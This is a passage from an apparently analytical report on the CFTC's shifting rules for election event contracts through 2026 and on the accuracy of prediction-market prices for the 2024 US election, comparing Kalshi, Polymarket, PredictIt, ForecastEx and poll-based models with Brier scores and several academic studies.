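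ForecastEx objected mainly to the word "involve", for which the CFTC had offered only dictionary definitions, some as loose as "relate to or affect". By that definition, a contract on a drought index might involve war because researchers have linked climate to armed conflict, and a contract on a state's revenue might involve crime because some of the revenue comes from fines. ForecastEx suggested that a contract should count as involving a listed activity only if that activity is likely to determine the outcome. It would also have counted close substitutes, such as a contract on whether Kansas City will hold a victory parade just after the Super Bowl, to stop exchanges from evading the test.

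ForecastEx also objected to defining gaming by what the trader was doing, since people can gamble with almost any derivative, including stock options that expire the same day. It argued in its letter that if the CFTC labelled only some products as gambling, a dishonest adviser could present the others as respectable investments. This is a fair point, and it uses the CFTC's own worry about confused customers against its proposal. But it doesn't show that election contracts are good for those customers, a question ForecastEx avoided.

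The most prescient warning in ForecastEx's letter was that if Kalshi won its lawsuit, much of the proposal would lose its legal basis, which was the CFTC's reading of the statute. The CFTC had already noted that if it lost on "gaming", it might instead consider whether election betting was "similar to" gaming. ForecastEx replied that this would change the legal basis so much that the agency would probably have to propose the rule again. Kalshi won a month later, and the CFTC never finished the rule.

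### Giving up the ban

Donald Trump's victory put the commission under Republican control. In May 2025, with Pham as acting chairman, the CFTC dropped its appeal. Cobb's decision therefore stood, but the appeals court never ruled on whether she had read the statute correctly.

The 2024 proposal remained pending for another nine months. In his first public remarks in the post, the next chairman, Michael Selig, told staff to withdraw it, according to FIA's *CFTC announces new prediction markets rule process* (2026). The agency did so on 4 February 2026. Selig called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Withdraws Proposal Banning Prediction Market Sports Betting* (2026). The agency also cited its continuing disputes with the states over who regulates event contracts as a reason, according to Orrick's *CFTC withdraws proposed rule and staff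 advisory on event contracts* (2026).

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a replacement that rejected much of what it had argued before. It now thought its reasoning for banning Nadex's election contracts in 2012 was incorrect, because Congress had not revived the old requirement that a contract serve an economic purpose. It found the exchange between Feinstein and Lincoln of little use, since the two senators seemed to have different kinds of contract in mind. It also said the statute does not allow the automatic ban it had proposed in 2024, because the CFTC must find that contracts are against the public interest before banning them.

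The CFTC also changed its view of what these contracts are for. In 2023 it faulted Kalshi's contracts as poor hedges, but in 2026 it proposed to consider whether a contract's price provides useful information, along with the risk of manipulation and the exchange's ability to run the market properly.

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that a contract now "involves" a listed activity only if an event in that activity determines the payout. That is close to the test ForecastEx had suggested two years earlier, and to Cobb's reading. Contracts on election results should therefore stay outside the special rule, while a contract on an assassination would still fall within it. The rule takes effect 60 days after the Federal Register publishes it.

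The CFTC kept some of the concern for customers in a separate proposal, which it had issued the day before. According to Gayed, the proposal would restrict the advertising of event contracts, undisclosed paid promotion, "risk-free" bonuses, displays that look like a bookmaker's odds, and payment by credit card. Brokers could still sell election contracts, but the limits would affect how they do so. This would matter to Robinhood, which Gayed describes as the largest publicly traded retail broker distributing event contracts.

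The CFTC also changed how it used state law. In 2023 it cited state bans on election betting as a reason to prohibit Kalshi's contracts. In October 2026 it proposed rules stating that it has authority over contracts on politics and other subjects. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the proposal as an effort to put such contracts beyond the states' reach.

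No federal ban on election contracts was pending at the November 2026 midterm elections. To impose one, a later commission would have to undo the December rule or use the power to name a "similar activity", and either would require new rulemaking. In September, Shaw (2026) had objected in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that regulators friendly to the industry were misapplying the statute and binding the agency with its own procedures.

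## How accurate the election prices were

After the 2024 election, the markets seemed to pass the CFTC's later test of whether prices provide useful information. Donald Trump won 312 electoral votes to Kamala Harris's 226. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) gives Polymarket's forecast as 58 to 42 in Trump's favour, while most poll-based forecasts showed a very close race. However, one election is weak evidence of whether the 58% forecast was accurate.

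### Scoring a single result

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Trump won, so a 58% forecast of his victory scores (0.58 − 1)² = 0.176, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If Harris had won, the scores would have been 0.336 and 0.25.

Most of the 0.074 difference between the two forecasts is luck. If Trump's true chance was 58%, then over many such elections the 58% forecast would average 0.244 and the 50% forecast 0.25, putting the 58% forecast ahead by less than 0.007. If his true chance was 50%, the 58% forecast would be behind by the same amount. Trump could easily win a single election in either case. It would take about 150 independent elections, or 600 years of presidential races, to distinguish 58% favourites from even chances with ordinary statistical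 confidence.

State results add less evidence than their number suggests. Trump won all seven battleground states. The day before the election, according to Torres (2024), in *Harris Odds Improve Sharply, With the Election Now a Dead Heat*, ForecastEx's prices gave Harris these chances:

- Arizona, 22%
- North Carolina, 33%
- Georgia, 35%
- Nevada, 41%
- Pennsylvania, 42%
- Wisconsin, 56%
- Michigan, 63%

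If the seven races were independent, those prices would imply about a 2% chance of a Trump sweep. The real chance was much higher, because polls that underestimate a candidate in Pennsylvania tend to underestimate him in Michigan too. A forecaster who slightly underestimated Trump nationally therefore probably underestimated him in all seven states.

### Markets against poll-based models

The most thorough comparison comes from Crane and Strumpf, who scored eight forecasters every day from 7 October to 5 November and averaged the results. Five were markets: Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt, the British betting exchange Betfair, and a consensus of about two dozen UK bookmakers. The other three were statistical models built on polls: Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist. These are the average Brier scores:

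| Forecaster | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | – | – |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
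| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

Every market scored better than every model on the presidency, and Kalshi scored better than both available models in each of the seven states. However, the order in the presidential column mostly follows the probability each forecaster gave a Trump win. Polymarket averaged 59.5%, Kalshi about 57%, PredictIt 53% and the models 50 to 51%. If Harris had won, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.25 for the models, about 0.33 for Kalshi and about 0.35 for Polymarket, reversing the order.

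The average daily score can also reward a model for a predictable error if the error happens to favour the eventual winner, as Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*. Silver's model made such an error after the Democratic convention in August. It allowed for a temporary bounce for Harris in the polls, and when none came, it counted the flat polls against her. Trump's chance drifted up for two weeks and then back down. Crane and Strumpf scored a later month, but a longer average would have rewarded the model for this error.

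Sethi and colleagues prefer to ask whether a trader who trusted a model could have made money against the market. Crane and Strumpf ran a simple version of this test on Kalshi, with the trader making one purchase each day. If a model put Trump's chances at 50% and Kalshi put them at 57%, the trader bought one Harris contract for 43 cents. On the presidency, a trader following Silver Bulletin or FiveThirtyEight would have lost 92 cents per dollar staked, and one following The Economist would have lost everything. But this test depends on the same single outcome. If Harris had won, each 43-cent contract would have paid a dollar.

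The Senate races are more informative because the results were mixed. Democrats won close races in Michigan and Wisconsin, for example, so leaning Republican did not help everywhere. Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight shrinks to 0.004 in these races. A trader who used FiveThirtyEight's forecasts to bet against Kalshi's prices would have made 5 cents per dollar, while one who used The Economist's would have lost 7 cents.

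FiveThirtyEight did clearly better than Kalshi in the House districts. Kalshi opened those markets only six days before the election, and customers spent $236,000 on them. Kalshi's score of 0.241 is barely better than the 0.25 earned by giving every candidate a 50% chance. FiveThirtyEight was also ahead on which party would control the House, at 0.233 against Kalshi's 0.264. Crane and Strumpf think that thin markets gave traders too little reason to correct bad prices, though they concede that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

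Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues also judged Polymarket better than polls, especially in the swing states, in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025). Their comparison is less useful because they used raw polls, and a poll in which 48% of voters support Trump does not mean he has a 48% chance of winning.

### Whether unrepresentative traders biased the price

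Before the election, critics attributed the markets' lean towards Trump to the traders, who they said were mostly young men, many of them cryptocurrency enthusiasts. Crane and Strumpf tested this explanation using anonymised records of election trades supplied by Kalshi. The critics were right about the traders, about 86% of whom were male and just over half under 30.

They drew the wrong conclusion from it, at least on Kalshi. Weighted by money, the traders lived in areas that had voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of the money went to Republican positions. People who made only one trade, which is the closest trading comes to simply showing support for a candidate, put 73% of their presidential money on Harris. Casual traders from more Republican areas did buy more Republican contracts. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and when Crane and Strumpf weighted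 this group by money, they detected no relation between local politics and the side a trader took.

The 28% figure mostly reflects where a small number of heavy traders live, since 1% of zip codes supplied 77% of the volume. The pattern across casual and heavy traders is better evidence, and it makes it unlikely that partisan loyalty moved Kalshi's price much.

Crane and Strumpf also argue that the heaviest traders paid fair prices. On average these traders paid 51.8 cents per contract, and 50.8% of their positions won. But most of this group's money came from traders who bought both sides. Someone who buys equal numbers of Trump contracts at 60 cents and Harris contracts at 40 cents pays 50 cents on average and wins half the time. The same would be true at 90 and 10 cents. The small gap between the group's average price and its win rate is therefore little evidence of whether 60 cents was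 the right price for Trump.

Crane and Strumpf also acknowledge limits to their work. They inferred traders' sex and used the vote in a trader's zip code as a proxy for the trader's own politics. They also cannot tell whether Kalshi's traders worked out the price themselves or copied it from Polymarket. Kalshi has an obvious interest in these findings, and other researchers would need its cooperation to check them.

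### A much lower success rate across all markets

Clinton and Huang (2025) reached a far less favourable result in *Prediction Markets?*, which examined more than 2,500 political markets on Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. They counted a market as correct if its price leaned towards the actual outcome. In the paper's latest version, 93% of active markets on PredictIt were correct on election eve, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

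Jack Such, Kalshi's head of media relations, told DL News in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets". He thought the right measure was calibration, meaning that events priced at 20% should happen 20% of the time. By that measure, he said, Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate".

Such has a good point about the percentages. If 100 markets are priced at 60% and exactly 60 of the events happen, the prices are perfect, but the markets' success rate by Clinton and Huang's count is only 60%. Equally well-priced markets at 95% would have a rate of 95%, so an exchange can raise its success rate by listing easier questions.

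But calibration isn't a sufficient measure of accuracy either. If 30% of all questions resolve Yes, an exchange that prices every one of them at 30 cents is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. There is also some reason to doubt the claim that prices were "almost perfectly" calibrated. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders systematically bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No, though it did not study elections in particular.

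Much of the difference in accuracy between exchanges came from the mix of questions they listed. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche markets, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. These were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang controlled for market type, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

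Clinton and Huang's results are compatible with Crane and Strumpf's because the two studies measured different things. Crane and Strumpf scored probabilities over a month in contests for office and compared them with poll-based models. Clinton and Huang checked how often prices in every kind of political market were on the correct side of 50%, and compared that rate with chance. PredictIt had the highest success rate of the three exchanges but the worst presidential Brier score of any market. On election eve, its best-known market wrongly favored Harris, at 55 cents to Trump's 53, according to Fox Business' *Trump dominating over Harris in betting markets ahead of Election Day*.

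Clinton and Huang found that, among markets of the same type, those with more trading were not more accurate. This finding counts against Crane and Strumpf's explanation for Kalshi's poor House scores.

### Different prices for the same outcome

Clinton told DL News that accuracy was not really the point of the paper. He was more concerned that exchanges priced the same outcome differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders were responding to the same political news, prices on the exchanges should have moved together.

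Some of the evidence that the election was mispriced is weaker than it sounds. A Trump contract and a Harris contract should together cost about $1, and on 62 of the 65 days before the election they did not. But on a high-fee exchange like PredictIt, fees reduce the profit a trader can make when the total is $1.08, and the $850 limit caps what anyone can earn by correcting the price. Clinton and Huang also found that contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7 points and a Republican win by 6 to 7 points sometimes rose or fell together. This is not necessarily a mistake, because both should rise if traders come to expect a less close race.

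In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices tended to fall the day after they rose, which suggests that traders overreacted. *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) found a clear case after the June debate between Trump and Joe Biden. Trump's price on Polymarket jumped by about 11 cents, but four hours after the debate began it was only 2 cents above its starting level.

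*Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared the chances of a Trump win implied by prices at nine venues: Polymarket, Betfair, Kalshi and six bookmakers. The highest and lowest were 6.2 percentage points apart on average. This overstates the disagreement, because the paper did not remove the profit margin that bookmakers build into their odds. The gap averaged 7.2 points before Kalshi opened its election markets and 4.2 afterwards. Kalshi's arrival may have narrowed the gap, but election day was also getting closer.

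They also estimated which venues led by treating all the prices as noisy versions of one underlying probability and estimating where changes in that probability appeared first. Over January to November, Polymarket accounted for about 48% of the movement and Betfair for 37%, while the bookmakers mostly followed. For the last month, the estimates are 44% for Polymarket and 41% for Kalshi, but the 90% intervals are very wide, from 1% to 65% for Polymarket and from 1% to 42% for Kalshi.

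Another problem with the Kalshi estimate is that Aktuğ and Torul give the range of Kalshi's Trump price as 49% to 58%. Kalshi's best possible daily Brier score in that range would be 0.176, so it could average 0.185 only if the price stayed near 57% almost all month. The price varied more than that, since Ma (2024), in *Prediction markets suddenly shift away from Trump as campaign enters final stretch*, reported 64.6% on 29 October and 51% on 3 November. Those prices are consistent with Crane and Strumpf's score, but the first is outside Aktuğ and Torul's range, so Aktuğ and Torul's results for Kalshi deserve little weight.

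They attribute Polymarket's lead over five-minute intervals, and Betfair's over an hour, to Polymarket's automatic pricing formula. This explanation is also doubtful, because Tsang and Yang describe Polymarket as matching traders' orders in an order book, much as Betfair and Kalshi do.

Aktuğ and Torul's data help reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Crane and Strumpf say that Kalshi and Polymarket tracked each other closely, while Clinton says that price changes were largely unrelated. Between Polymarket and six other venues, the correlation of price levels was 0.87 to 0.95, but the correlation of five-minute changes was almost zero. Prices can follow the same path over weeks and still move separately from moment to moment. Such separate movement is unsurprising over five minutes but more worrying over a whole day, the interval Clinton and Huang used, because news has had time to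 reach every exchange.

### The French trader on Polymarket

One possible reason for the gaps is a French trader, known as Théo, who bet heavily on Trump through several Polymarket accounts. DL News reported $42 million in outstanding bets on a Republican win. At one point Théo held more than 20% of the Trump Yes shares, while the largest holder of Harris Yes shares had 7%. Rajiv Sethi suggested to the Wall Street Journal that Polymarket's high Trump prices probably resulted from manipulation. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

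But a trader can distort a price without meaning to. During the last month, Polymarket's Trump price averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's, and Crane and Strumpf do not try to estimate how much of that gap Théo caused. The Brier scores cannot show whether he distorted the price, because the gap accounts for essentially all of Polymarket's lead over Kalshi in those scores. If Théo pushed the price too high, he improved Polymarket's score by doing so.

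Judging whether a price was too high requires a separate estimate of Trump's true chance. In *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Saiegh derived one from options on the S&P 500 stock index and concluded that prediction markets tended to overestimate Trump's chances, while poll-based models underestimated them. This approach is reasonable, but it assumes that stock traders had the odds right.

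Researchers also disagree about whether limits on traders would help. Clinton and Huang argue that Polymarket's near-unlimited stakes let one person move a market. Crane and Strumpf argue that PredictIt's limit keeps well-informed traders from correcting the price, and they cite PredictIt's poor score on the presidential race. PredictIt's high success rate supports the opposite view, but neither result isolates the effect of the limit.

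### What is known about ForecastEx and Robinhood

None of the three main studies includes ForecastEx, but its owner and the press published some of its prices. The table compares the chance of a Trump win, in per cent, on four exchanges:

| Date | ForecastEx | Kalshi | Polymarket | PredictIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | 53 | – | 57.7 | – |
| 29 October | 68 | 64.6 | – | 60 |
| 3 November | 54 | 51 | – | 51 |
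| Election eve | about 54 | 55 | 58 | 53 |

The mid-October prices come from Torres's *Trump Takes Lead in Presidential Contract* (2024) and from Fortune (2024). The prices for 29 October and 3 November come from Ma. For election eve, Torres gave only Harris's price on ForecastEx, 46%, so Trump's price is inferred. The Polymarket figure of 58 is the final forecast that Undark reports.

ForecastEx at first gave Trump lower odds than the other large markets did. On 9 October it had Harris ahead at 52%, while Kalshi and Polymarket already had Trump above the poll-based models. By the end of the month, Trump's price on ForecastEx was higher than on Kalshi. On election eve it was close to Kalshi's and below Polymarket's, giving ForecastEx a Brier score of about 0.21, against 0.20 for Kalshi and 0.18 for Polymarket. Finance Magnates also found the three markets close together just before the election,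 with Trump at 54% on ForecastEx, 52% on Kalshi and 56% on Polymarket.

Prices moved most sharply in the last week. Thomas Peterffy, the founder and chairman of Interactive Brokers, said Harris had gained 8 points in a day on trading of about $40 million. He attributed this to news and thought manipulation unlikely. Peterffy is not a neutral judge, but Kalshi's price moved the same way that week, which supports his view.

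On election morning, InvestmentNews' *Interactive Brokers election bettors give Trump the edge* listed Trump at 59% and Harris at 43%. ForecastEx displays the highest current bids, not completed trades, according to Interactive Brokers' *Presidential Forecast Contract Odds Become Tighter* (2024). The two percentages add up to 102, about what one would expect when Robinhood's customers could buy only Yes. Scaled to total 100, Trump's share is 58%, the same figure Torres (2024) reported later that morning in *Trump Odds Rally on Election Day*.

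ForecastEx's prices on election eve favoured the winner in five of the seven battleground states, missing Michigan and Wisconsin. Their average Brier score across the seven was 0.191. Kalshi's score for the same states was 0.182, but that is an average over a month, so the two scores do not show which exchange was more accurate. ForecastEx's prices were right about the Senate, where they gave Democrats an 18% chance of a majority, and wrong about the House, where they gave Democrats a 53% chance.

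Robinhood sold ForecastEx's contracts, so its customers' prices were as accurate as ForecastEx's. Ng, Peng, Tao and Zhou (2025) compared contracts that traded on Robinhood, Polymarket, Kalshi and PredictIt. According to Tsang and Yang's summary, which platform's prices led depended on how easy it was to trade there relative to the others, and on whether large trades were mostly buying or selling. Robinhood's election contracts had traded for only nine days by election day, so there is little data for judging whether its prices led or followed.
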